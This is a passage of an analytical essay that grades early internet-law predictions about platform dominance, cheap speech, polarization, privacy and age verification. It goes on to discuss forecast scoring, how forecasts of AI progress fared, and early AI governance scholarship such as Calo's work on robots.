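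The proposed remedies had mixed results. P3P failed, largely because nobody made websites describe their privacy practices truthfully, and whether people should have property rights in their data remains undecided. Statutes on the European model partly succeeded, changing what the largest companies do, though later and less than their supporters hoped. The measures with the clearest effects were the iPhone's separate prompt for permission to track users and the fixed damages in Illinois's biometric privacy law. Froomkin had suggested versions of both in 2000.

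## Platform power and online harm, which few foresaw

Testing only the best-known early articles flatters the field. A harder test starts with the problems that have kept legislators busy since about 2016 and asks who had described them before 2006. Five have led to major laws:

- Dominance by a few companies. In 2022 the European Union passed the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms.
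- Harassment. Britain's Online Safety Act created new offences for threatening messages and unwanted sexual images.
- False information. The EU makes the largest platforms assess whether their services endanger elections or public debate.
- Recommendation algorithms. New York passed a law in 2024 to stop platforms from giving under-18s "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent.
- Harm to children. Australia became the first country to keep under-16s off large social media platforms.

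None of these was a main subject of early cyberlaw, except for children's access to pornography. A few people did describe parts of them.

### Feudal estates

In *Western Frontier or Feudal Society?* (2002), the law professor Alfred Yen compared the internet to medieval Europe. Enthusiasts were then comparing it to the American West, on the theory that both flourished because governments left them alone. Yen replied that the real frontier had been a place of genocide and lawlessness. He preferred the feudal comparison because a feudal lord owned the land and also governed the people who lived on it. A company that owned an online service could likewise decide who joined, what they discussed and how many others they could reach. Yen called these companies cyberlords and their users cyberserfs.

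He also doubted that users could protect themselves by leaving, since they were free to go in theory but practical difficulties kept many from doing so. Johnson and Post had assumed that users could protect themselves this way, and so had Goldsmith.

Economists already knew why leaving a network can be hard. A network becomes more useful to each member as others join, so someone who leaves alone loses her contacts. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained this to business readers in *Information Rules* (1998). The US government was suing Microsoft at the time, partly because of a similar effect in operating systems.

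In *Revisiting the Western Frontier* (2020), Yen thought his earlier article was right in its general direction but had lacked imagination. He had pictured a large estate as something like AOL, but by May 2019 investors valued Facebook at about $558 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, at about $800 billion each. He had assumed that companies would track what people did online, but hadn't pictured phones that report where their owners go or watches that record when their wearers fall asleep.

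He had also thought that a company's political power would not extend beyond its own website. He did not foresee that people would get so much of their political news through these companies, that the companies could profit from recommending stories without much regard for whether they were true, or that Facebook and Google would place staff in election campaigns, free of charge, to advise on reaching voters.

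AOL fits Yen's argument poorly because its users did leave. In 2009 Adam Thierer cited its decline as a reason not to fear closed services. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube now compete with it for users' time. Users do move between platforms, but mostly to another very large company that also sets the rules and tracks them, which is closer to Yen's picture than to Thierer's.

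### Cheap speech

Eugene Volokh's *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do* (1995) is probably the most accurate detailed forecast of the period. Volokh argued that publishers and record companies rejected most work because printing, shipping and shelf space cost money. He expected networks to remove most of those costs, so that many more people could publish and audiences would have much more to choose from. He described a database holding nearly all recorded music, films that people could start whenever they liked, and books on handheld devices.

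He expected newspapers to lose most of their classified advertising, which had supplied about 40 percent of their advertising revenue in the late 1980s. American newspapers took in nearly $20 billion from classifieds in 2000 and less than $6 billion in 2010.

Volokh also listed drawbacks. People would find it easier to avoid opinions they disliked, and they would have less common knowledge to argue from. Some new speakers would not bother to check their facts. Cheap distribution would also help the Ku Klux Klan, some of whose chapters were dormant because they had no money. Politicians could send small groups of voters arguments they would rather not make in public. He took these dangers seriously, including "falsehoods with an audience in the millions", but he thought government regulation of content was more dangerous.

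His main mistake was to predict that power would pass from intermediaries to speakers and listeners. He thought that if one online service refused to carry gangsta rap, another would take the business, because starting a national service would be cheap. He was right about the cost, but a new social network starts without an audience, so a speaker banned from Facebook gains little by moving to one.

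Volokh himself recognised in 2021 that intermediaries were again deciding what people could say. In *The Return to Intermediary Control*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the blog he founded, he wrote that this control was looser than a newspaper editor's, since Facebook rejected only a tiny fraction of posts, but "more oligarchical than ever" because three companies held so much of it. Later events support him. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored thousands of banned accounts, and in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States.

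Other scholars have mostly praised the forecast but disliked the result. Richard Hasen called the article "remarkably prescient" in the abstract he posted on Election Law Blog. He also wrote that cheap speech was endangering democracy, in a newspaper piece excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cheap speech and what it has done (to American democracy)*.

Magarian (2021), in *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy*, agreed that Volokh had been right about access. Within a decade of Volokh's article, more than 53 million American adults had posted something online. In a 2014 survey, 87 percent of American internet users said the internet had made them better informed, though people may not be good judges of that. But Magarian pointed out that attention is as scarce as ever, so speakers with money can buy it much as they once bought airtime. According to Goldman, in *Previewing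 the "Lessons from the First Internet Ages" Symposium*, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, was disappointed that it had a few publishers and many readers. He had expected people to publish as freely as they read.

Magarian also blamed cheap speech for the decline of professional journalism. Volokh foresaw that the loss of classified advertising would hurt newspapers, but he treated it mainly as a reason for them to go electronic.

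Volokh republished his article on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* (2025) to see what he had got right and wrong. Few other scholars of the period have reviewed their own work this way.

### The Daily Me

Volokh discussed closed-mindedness in a few paragraphs. Cass Sunstein, a constitutional scholar then at the University of Chicago, wrote a book about it, *Republic.com* (2001), in which he asked what would happen to democracy if everyone read a "Daily Me", an online newspaper containing only the topics and opinions they had chosen.

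In *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, Sunstein drew on social psychology to describe group polarization. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. Researchers had observed this in more than a dozen countries, and Sunstein expected it to happen online, where like-minded people could easily find one another. He also described cascades, in which people accept and repeat a claim because others seem to believe it. His description fairly accounts for the way many false stories now spread.

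Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, began by granting that people could now learn far more, and much faster. In an afterword to the paperback of his book, he called the internet good for democracy on balance. He also said he had described a world that could come about, without claiming that it would, so the book is a warning rather than a prediction.

Critics thought the danger was small. The sociologist Michael Schudson wrote in *Shaking Hands* that people also share experiences in everyday life, so the concern was "not misplaced but it is exaggerated." Hunter, in *Philippic.com*, a 2002 review, doubted that anyone could filter information as perfectly as Sunstein supposed and thought he had misapplied the research on polarization.

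The first large test came during the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues first measured what American adults saw on Facebook, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). The median user got 50.4 percent of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7 percent from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what the median user saw, so for most people Facebook did not closely resemble the Daily Me.

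The researchers then changed the feeds of some of the 23,377 volunteers for three months. Like-minded sources fell to 36 percent of what these people saw, compared with 54 percent in the control group. Eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, did not measurably change. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, a small amount compared with how much people's attitudes differ. In a companion experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

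Neither experiment could show what would happen if the whole platform changed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the objection that if an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and everyone will see the results whatever their own settings. In that study, Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts picked by the engagement algorithm than after reading posts in chronological order.

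Newer work on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another reason why turning an algorithm off changes so little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine, by about 0.12 standard deviations overall. People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after switching it off. Only about a quarter of the participants had started on the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users. The algorithm didn't change how much users disliked the other party.

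The strongest evidence that feeds can change how people feel about the other party comes from *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). The researchers used a browser extension to show 1,256 X users more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. After ten days, those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. Nobody knows whether the change lasts, but it was about as large as Americans usually undergo in three years, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

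Together, the experiments suggest that hostile content matters more than agreement. That fits *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of how opinions spread, which finds that echo chambers tend to appear alongside polarization without directly causing it.

Sunstein and Volokh also assumed that readers would choose for themselves. Volokh even predicted a service that would suggest songs to people who liked Tom Waits, but he expected human reviewers to supply the judgments and listeners to set the mix. On the platforms that came to dominate, a company chooses what people see, using predictions about what will keep each person there. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum, neither of them a law professor, came closer in a 2000 article on the politics of search engines, where they argued that ranking systematically favours some sites over others.

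### Harassment and children

Volokh thought that sexual harassment on electronic bulletin boards "might just be a special case" of an existing legal debate. For lack of space, his forecast had also left out bulletin boards, mailing lists and newsgroups, where strangers talked to one another and much of the abuse happened.

Others were already writing about online harm. In December 1993 the journalist Julian Dibbell reported on LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world where one user had taken control of other people's characters and described them taking part in sexual violence. The same year, the linguist Susan Herring reported that a small minority of men dominated two academic mailing lists, partly through an adversarial style. Legal scholars knew about LambdaMOO but were more interested in its politics. In a 1996 article, for instance, Jennifer Mnookin studied how its users had built their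 own legal system.

In 2009 Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Cyber Civil Rights* that online mobs were driving women and minorities off the internet and that civil rights law should protect them. A 2020 Pew survey found that 41 percent of American adults had experienced some form of online harassment and that a third of women under 35 had been sexually harassed online.

Volokh's 2021 article described how American law had responded to online harm. Damages don't deter people who have no money, so trial judges had begun ordering them to stop posting about their victims, sometimes in very broad terms. States had also passed laws against impersonation and against publishing intimate images without consent, and prosecutors were still using criminal libel laws that many lawyers had thought obsolete.

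Early legal writing about children online was mostly about pornography, which Lessig and others expected software to keep away from them. *Web of Deception*, a 1996 report by the Center for Media Education, a Washington advocacy group, instead described companies that designed websites to hold children's attention while collecting data about them. The group's campaign helped produce the children's privacy law of 1998. That law limits the collection of data from under-13s but does little about design that holds their attention, the subject of the addiction trials of 2026.

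### Why the field missed them

The early debate was about states and users. Goldsmith and Post argued over whether governments could control individuals, and firms came up mostly as a means of enforcement. Few people asked what the firms themselves would want.

The companies that later mattered also looked weak or did not exist, so a warning in 1999 about Google's power would have seemed eccentric. Google's revenue that year was about $220,000, Amazon lost about $720 million, and Facebook did not open until 2004.

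Censorship took up most of the remaining attention, and civil liberties lawyers spent years fighting the indecency laws of 1996 and 1998. Communications of the ACM describes lawyers as confident that the internet was "all bark and no bite". People at internet companies felt the same. Nicole Wong, a former Google lawyer whose essay Goldman excerpted, recalled that the company's worst fear was that a country would block its services. She did not foresee the "broad and coordinated weaponization" of those services by trolls and foreign governments. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, felt he had failed his community by not preparing for disinformation. People who ran the services missed these problems too, so legal training can't be the whole explanation for why lawyers missed them.

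Yen blamed himself and his profession. He wrote that he was not enough of a futurist, and that "legal scholarship is not a genre where speculation is encouraged". His article contained almost no analysis of cases, and one law review editor told him it was perhaps the most interesting piece he had read but that he didn't know what his journal would do with it. Scholars cited it less than his other work. Yen's explanation is partly right, but the *Yale Law Journal* published pages of Volokh's speculation about music shops, and a university press published Sunstein. Volokh, though, was writing for a symposium on emerging media whose editors had asked about the future.

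### The four questions

Yen was right that dominance would be a problem. Volokh was right that cheap speech would bring extremists, falsehoods and narrower reading along with its benefits, but wrong that intermediaries would lose their power. Sunstein was partly right. Americans have become more hostile to their political opponents and false stories spread easily online, but few people get their news from anything like the fully personalized "Daily Me" he described. Legal scholars before 2006 made almost no predictions about harassment or addictive design that could be checked against what happened.

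Yen was partly right about the mechanism. He saw that users would find it hard to leave, but he expected the estates to be separate websites. Volokh correctly traced the changes to the falling cost of distribution but overlooked the cost of gathering an audience. Sunstein's mechanism has the least support, since Facebook users who saw fewer like-minded posts did not become more moderate.

Yen and Sunstein gave no dates for their predictions. Volokh expected music to change first, and it did. He thought video on demand would arrive immediately or within several years, but Netflix did not start streaming until 2007.

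The remedies are undecided. Yen favoured some regulation but admitted in 2020 that he still had no good solution. By then he suspected that the most powerful cyberlord might be government, because police could demand the companies' data. The Digital Markets Act is the first serious attempt to limit the platforms' power, and it is too recent to judge. Volokh wanted to leave First Amendment law alone, and the Supreme Court largely has. Whether that has worked depends on how much weight one gives the harms he listed.

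In *The Daily We*, Sunstein proposed that media companies disclose how far they were serving democratic goals, and that the law require this if they would not do it voluntarily. The EU now requires platforms to explain how their recommendations work, and the largest must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The experiment on X suggests that such a feed may do little for people who have already used the algorithmic one for years.

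## What separated the good predictions from the bad

Including those by Yen, Volokh and Sunstein, twelve predictions from 1992 to 2002 are specific enough to grade on the four questions. In the grades below, "partly right" means that a scholar got one part of a claim right and another part wrong.

| Prediction | Problem | Mechanism | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perritt (1992) and Goldman (1994): liability rules would make firms remove too much or leave victims with nobody to sue | Right | Partly right | Undecided | Undecided |
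| Johnson (1994): online activity would leave footprints that make people easier to track | Right | Partly right | Undecided | Undecided |
| Barlow (1994): copyright would collapse | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Undecided |
| Volokh (1995): cheap speech would shift power from intermediaries to speakers and listeners | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right | Undecided |
| Johnson and Post (1996): national law would lose its hold online | Partly right | Wrong | Undecided | Partly right |
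| Stefik (1996) and Lessig (1999): software would enforce copyright | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Undecided |
| Goldsmith (1998): ordinary law would cope with borders | Right | Partly right | Right | Partly right |
| Kang (1998), Froomkin (2000) and others: commerce would end online privacy | Right | Partly right | Partly right | Partly right |
| Lessig (1999): the internet would come to demand identification | Partly right | Partly right | Wrong | Undecided |
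| Sunstein (2001): personalised news would divide the public | Partly right | Wrong | Undecided | Undecided |
| Yen (2002): online companies would rule their users like feudal lords | Right | Partly right | Undecided | Undecided |
| Post (2002): the scale of online activity would break settled rules of jurisdiction | Partly right | Partly right | Undecided | Undecided |

Five of the twelve scholars or pairs were right about the problem, and seven were partly right. None was fully right about the mechanism; ten were partly right and two were wrong. On timing, only Goldsmith was right, three were partly right, two were wrong, and six gave no dates that anyone could check. Three remedies were partly right and nine are undecided.

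### How fragile the counts are

Of the 48 grades, 15 are undecided and 23 of the remaining 33 are "partly right". The scholars' score is 18 percent (6 of 33) if "partly right" counts as a miss and 88 percent (29 of 33) if it counts as a hit.

The results also depend on which rows the table includes. It omits Barlow's Declaration because he later described it as advocacy, and including it would put the only "wrong" in the problem column. Listing Kang, Froomkin, Schwartz, Cohen and Reidenberg separately would add four successes to that column, although all five made much the same forecast. Sunstein's mechanism could be scored as right or wrong, because the Facebook experiments count against his account of like-minded groups, but his account of how people come to repeat false claims still fits the evidence.

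A larger flaw is that the grades cover only what people wrote. Legal scholars before 2006 made almost no checkable predictions about harassment or addictive design, so neither topic has a row, and the field's worst failures don't lower its grades.

Still, one result would hold even if several of the grades changed. In all twelve cases, the scholar's grade for predicting the mechanism was no higher than the grade for predicting the problem, and in seven it was lower. Early scholars often predicted the right problem for partly mistaken reasons.

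### Incentives and impossibility

Most of the predictions combine several kinds of claim, and the claims about what technology makes impossible did badly. Johnson and Post were mostly wrong about filters, and Yahoo! underestimated how well it could identify its French users. Tim Lee made the same kind of mistake about encrypting web traffic when he assessed Lessig's predictions in 2009.

One reason is that such claims describe the technology of their time. A commenter on Lee's CITP Blog post accused both Lee and Lessig of "a Moore's Law fallacy", referring to the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The commenter thought Lessig hadn't grasped what a 50- to 100-fold increase in processing power and memory would mean. Networks had once passed data along without inspecting it, but ten years later many inspected, redirected or dropped it according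 to the carrier's policy.

Some predictions also failed because people treated a control as useless unless it worked on everyone. Whether that is correct depends on what the control is for. A national filter that stops nine people in ten largely works, because the tenth person's success doesn't help the other nine much. But a lock on a song fails as soon as one person breaks it, since everyone else can then get the unlocked copy. This is probably why Barlow's forecast about copying was so much more accurate than his forecast about national borders, although he thought the network was uncontrollable in both cases.

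Claims about incentives did better, and in each of these examples someone took the option that required the least money or effort. Perritt was right that a network facing legal trouble over one user would drop the user. Froomkin was right that shops could buy people's consent for a few cents at a time. Goldsmith expected governments to put pressure on payment firms, and Volokh expected classified advertising to leave newspapers for a cheaper medium.

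The incentive claims that failed mostly relied on customers to discipline companies. Johnson and Post expected unhappy users to leave, as did Goldsmith, and Lichtman and Posner expected them to punish providers that removed too much content. But users often didn't know what a company had done, or had nowhere comparable to go. Lessig's certificates instead failed because shops didn't need to know nearly as much about their customers as he supposed.

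Anyone sorting the claims today already knows how they turned out, which weakens this comparison. Someone sorting them in 1996 might well have classified Barlow's copyright forecast as a claim about incentives, since he argued from the low cost of making a copy.

Werbach (2018), in *The Song Remains the Same*, instead blames a "digital dichotomy", the habit of treating online activity as separate from the rest of life. He thinks it makes people too sceptical about legal protections and too worried about new technology. Grimmelmann (2019) gives this some support in *Continuity and Change*, a column in a computer science journal. He dates the end of the idea that the internet is a separate place to a 2003 case in which Intel compared an ex-employee's e-mails to its staff with breaking into its buildings. The court ignored the comparison and noted that the e-mails had not damaged Intel's servers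 or knocked them offline. Grimmelmann adds that most internet lawsuits concern familiar troubles such as ugly divorces, workplace harassment and fraud.

Werbach's explanation fits Johnson and Post, who made the least accurate predictions about mechanism and proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, but it doesn't fit Lessig, who rejected that idea and was still wrong about certificates and timing.

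### Problems and remedies

Nine of the twelve remedies are undecided, in most cases because no legislature adopted the scholar's proposal or because the closest law is too recent to judge. A proposal to change the law includes a forecast of what will happen if lawmakers adopt it, and nobody can score that forecast if they don't. The grades therefore don't quite show that the scholars were good at naming problems but bad at choosing remedies.

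Naming a problem was also easier than finding a remedy, since a network growing that fast was almost bound to produce more disputes. *The Regulated End of Internet Law*, a chapter from 2020, lists work from the 1990s and early 2000s that has held up. Most of the entries are diagnoses, including work on network effects, control through code and monopoly gatekeepers. The main remedy on the list is network neutrality, the rule that access providers should treat all traffic alike. The chapter credits the writers on gatekeepers with predicting the dominance of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The field's best-known articles don't discuss that dominance, so they would suggest a less generous assessment.

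The remedies that were tried tended to work when someone had both the power and a reason to enforce them. Registrars can transfer a domain name when an arbitration panel tells them to. Apple could refuse to distribute an app that tracked people without asking them. In Illinois, people whose faces a company had scanned could sue for a fixed sum. But nobody enforced P3P, and few senders of false copyright notices have had to pay damages. The scholars usually argued about the content of a rule and wrote much less about who would enforce it.

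The same chapter describes three views of regulation that people held in 1997. Some wanted the industry to regulate itself, while established broadcasters, newspapers and telephone companies wanted the state to regulate it. Others thought state regulation was inevitable once everyone was online, and hoped to keep it flexible. The chapter argues that co-regulation, a mixture of state and industry oversight, is displacing self-regulation. The EU's later Digital Services Act fits that description fairly well.

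### How verdicts change with the date

How accurate Lessig's *Code* seems can depend heavily on when it is judged. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2009) introduced a debate marking the book's tenth anniversary. In that debate, Declan McCullagh noted that Lessig had worried about software becoming the product of a small number of large companies, "which has not happened yet". Adam Thierer, who thought events so far supported his own view, wrote that readers would have to wait "another decade or so" to see whether Lessig's pessimism was justified.

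Sixteen years later, Lessig's predictions no longer looked too gloomy. Two companies, Apple and Google, supplied the operating systems for nearly all smartphones. Thierer had written that anonymity remained the norm online, but the campaign group Freedom House wrote in its 2025 report that online anonymity was "entering a period of crisis", according to Engadget's *The year age verification laws came for the open internet*. The same report found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for a fifteenth straight year. Lawfare reported that Australian rules in effect since December 2025 require search engines and access providers to use age checks to keep minors away from pornography and violent material. Omari (2025) reread *Code* in *Remembering Internet Openness* and asked how the early internet's open values had given way to disinformation.

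In 2000, Lessig's first example of the architectures he said were emerging was a certificate proving that a user is over 18. In 2009 that prediction would have looked wrong. The legal consensus against compulsory age checks lasted about two decades, according to *The Return of Age Verification Laws* in Communications of the ACM. It ended partly because Louisiana let private individuals, instead of state officials, sue sites that didn't check ages. Federal courts then dismissed challenges to such laws because the pornography companies had no official to sue. A site could raise a constitutional defense only after being sued, and losing once might bring thousands more claims. Some companies withdrew from these states and others began checking ages. Each company that complied made it harder for the rest to argue that the checks were an undue burden.

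The column called such laws "quite likely unconstitutional". The Supreme Court has since upheld the Texas law, which state officials enforce, so this careful expert's assessment of the earlier judgments is also out of date.

Predictions about digital money also look better or worse depending on when they are judged. In the 1990s some people hoped, and others feared, that encryption would put money beyond the reach of governments. The early experiments with digital cash failed, and anyone grading the forecast in 2005 would have marked it wrong. But Grimmelmann saw a direct line from those experiments to Bitcoin, and thought the disputes over regulating cryptocurrencies were almost exactly the ones that lawyers and technologists had anticipated two decades earlier. He wrote that they "just took a little longer to arrive than expected", though Bitcoin did not appear until 2009. Governments were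 not powerless, however. By the time he wrote, the American securities regulator was regularly shutting down fraudulent or unregistered sales of digital coins, as he noted in his column in Communications of the ACM.

Other predictions look worse now than they once did. Johnson and Post looked right in the late 1990s, when Western governments chose to leave the internet alone. Volokh's claim that intermediaries would lose power looked reasonable until a few platforms grew large. As of 2026, predictions of more control have held up better than predictions of less, but that could change.

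### Calibration and the Brier score

Weather forecasters avoid much of this trouble because they state probabilities. Their forecasts can be graded in two ways. Calibration compares stated confidence with results over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 75 percent chance to each of a hundred events, about 75 of them should happen. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, can grade a single forecast:

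Brier score = (probability stated − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

To apply this to Johnson and Post, someone has to turn their words into numbers. They wrote that efforts to control the flow of data across borders were "likely to prove futile". Suppose "likely" means 75 percent. If the efforts were not futile, the score is (0.75 − 0)², or about 0.56, more than twice as bad as guessing. Other readings of "likely" give very different scores:

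| Meaning of "likely" | Score if the controls proved futile | Score if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 75 percent | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Nobody knows which row Johnson and Post had in mind, and they may not have known either. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found the same problem in 1951. His colleagues had agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility", but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

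The outcome is just as hard to quantify. Government controls have worked well in China and against companies with local assets, but badly against small fraudsters. If a scorer calls that half right and enters 0.5, a 0.75 forecast that controls would fail gets a Brier score of (0.75 − 0.5)², or 0.06. Johnson and Post would have received the same score if every control had failed. "Partly right" may be a fair description of a law review article, but entering it in the formula produces a meaningless score.

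Grading several claims together doesn't help much. Johnson and Post also thought that financial regulators seemed likely to lose their battle, that filters would likely fail, and that new ways of resolving disputes "seem certain to prosper". If "likely" means 75 percent, "certain" means 95 percent, and domain-name arbitration counts as proof of the last claim, the average Brier score is 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for guessing. But the three misses all came from one belief, that governments couldn't reach people online, so they are closer to one mistake than three. Measuring calibration takes dozens of separate forecasts from the same person, and no early cyberlaw scholar left that many.

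Asking people for numbers doesn't remove the problem of wording. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a survey that asked AI experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress. The survey's report treated the answers as the probability that progress would be rapid. But a panellist who felt sure that progress would be moderate could still expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid". That panellist would have answered 20 percent to the survey's question, but close to zero if asked for the probability of rapid progress.

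### Forecasters who kept score

The best-known measured record of expert prediction is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which draws on more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they had trouble beating simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change or that recent trends would continue. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible happened. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many sources, and the ones journalists quoted most tended to be less accurate.

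Those simple rules may explain why Goldsmith has the best row in the table. He predicted almost no change: governments would go on applying their laws to whoever was within reach. Volokh and the privacy scholars were mostly extending a trend, the falling cost of storing and sending information. Neither method would have produced an article as famous as "Law and Borders", and both have limits. For example, someone assuming no change in 1995 would not have expected Section 230.

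Technology forecasts have a similar record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 a panel assembled by Richard Albright judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. For computing and communications, though, the figure was about 80 percent, which Albright attributed to steady, long-running trends in the underlying technology. Early internet scholars were therefore writing about technology that was unusually easy to predict. Their wrong predictions about law and business look worse by comparison, or suggest that those subjects are harder to predict.

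Forecasts about artificial intelligence have now been scored too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the 38 questions that had resolved from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions. Individuals in both groups did no better than the two rules that Tetlock's experts had failed to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

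Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Their Brier scores on that question were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. They overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. General optimism or pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain the errors. The institute also found no relation between people's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run dangers, so a good short-run record is little help in deciding whom to trust about those dangers.

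Forecasters continued to underestimate AI. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts were somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. However, median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, though they were 20 points too low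 on a cybersecurity test, partly because some people didn't extend the existing trend.

Even the assessment of a numerical forecast can change from one date to the next. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described in detail how AI might develop and gave figures that people could check. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) used a different measure and calculated that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario. These researchers were grading their own work, but because they had published numbers, readers could see which measure had changed.

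AI systems have also become good forecasters. In March 2026, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting skill, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had an interest in that result. By July, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024.

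Claims in early cyberlaw articles rarely resolve as clearly as the questions in ForecastBench, which come from prediction markets and published statistics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, such as how one party winning an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone proposing a law has to make this kind of forecast, and nobody has yet shown that people or machines can do it reliably.

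## How early AI governance scholarship is faring

Anticipatory AI governance scholarship is academic and think-tank work that proposes rules for AI problems its writers expect. The claims tested here date from 2015 to 2023. Some of the writers knew the early internet scholars' work well and hoped to learn from it. The AI forecasts have had less time to succeed or fail than Lessig's, and one of the main laws the writers discussed has only partly taken effect.

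### Calo's robots

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought the next wave of disputes would come from robots. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he argued that each transformative technology has a few essential qualities, which determine the legal questions it raises. He gave robots three:

- Embodiment: robots run on software but have bodies, so a fault in the code can injure someone.
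- Emergence: they can solve problems in ways that nobody programmed or predicted.
- Social valence: people respond to them almost as if they were alive. In Iraq, a bomb-disposal soldier ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot.

How well Calo's predictions held up depends partly on his definition of a robot. A robot had to act on the world, and he wrote that a technology does not act "merely by providing information in an intelligible format". Read strictly, that excludes a chatbot. He allowed for borderline cases, such as a projected human figure that talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on credit. He expected robotics to improve mostly by solving known technical problems. He also saw little sign that AI would approximate human intelligence in the foreseeable future, but ten years later AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical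 Olympiad.

Disputes over physical injuries did arise, but courts and prosecutors have mostly handled them with existing law. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat and not the company, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 article from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash that happened while its driver-assistance software was running. Calo had suggested larger changes, but the United States has not created the Federal Robotics Commission he proposed, or the new minor crime of deploying a machine that causes harm nobody intended.

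Calo's writing on machine speech, which he treated as an early sign of the robot problem, has held up better. He imagined a program that learns a guitarist's style and reproduces part of a real song without its user knowing, and asked who would be liable. In November 2025 a Munich court considered a similar question about song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised, and held OpenAI responsible rather than its users. But most of the large American lawsuits have been about copying works to train a model, which Calo mentioned only in passing. Two California judges ruled in June 2025 that such copying was fair use, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books.

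Calo also asked who should be responsible for a defamatory sentence that a program wrote and nobody intended. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, so the ruling gives little guidance for cases where the reader does.

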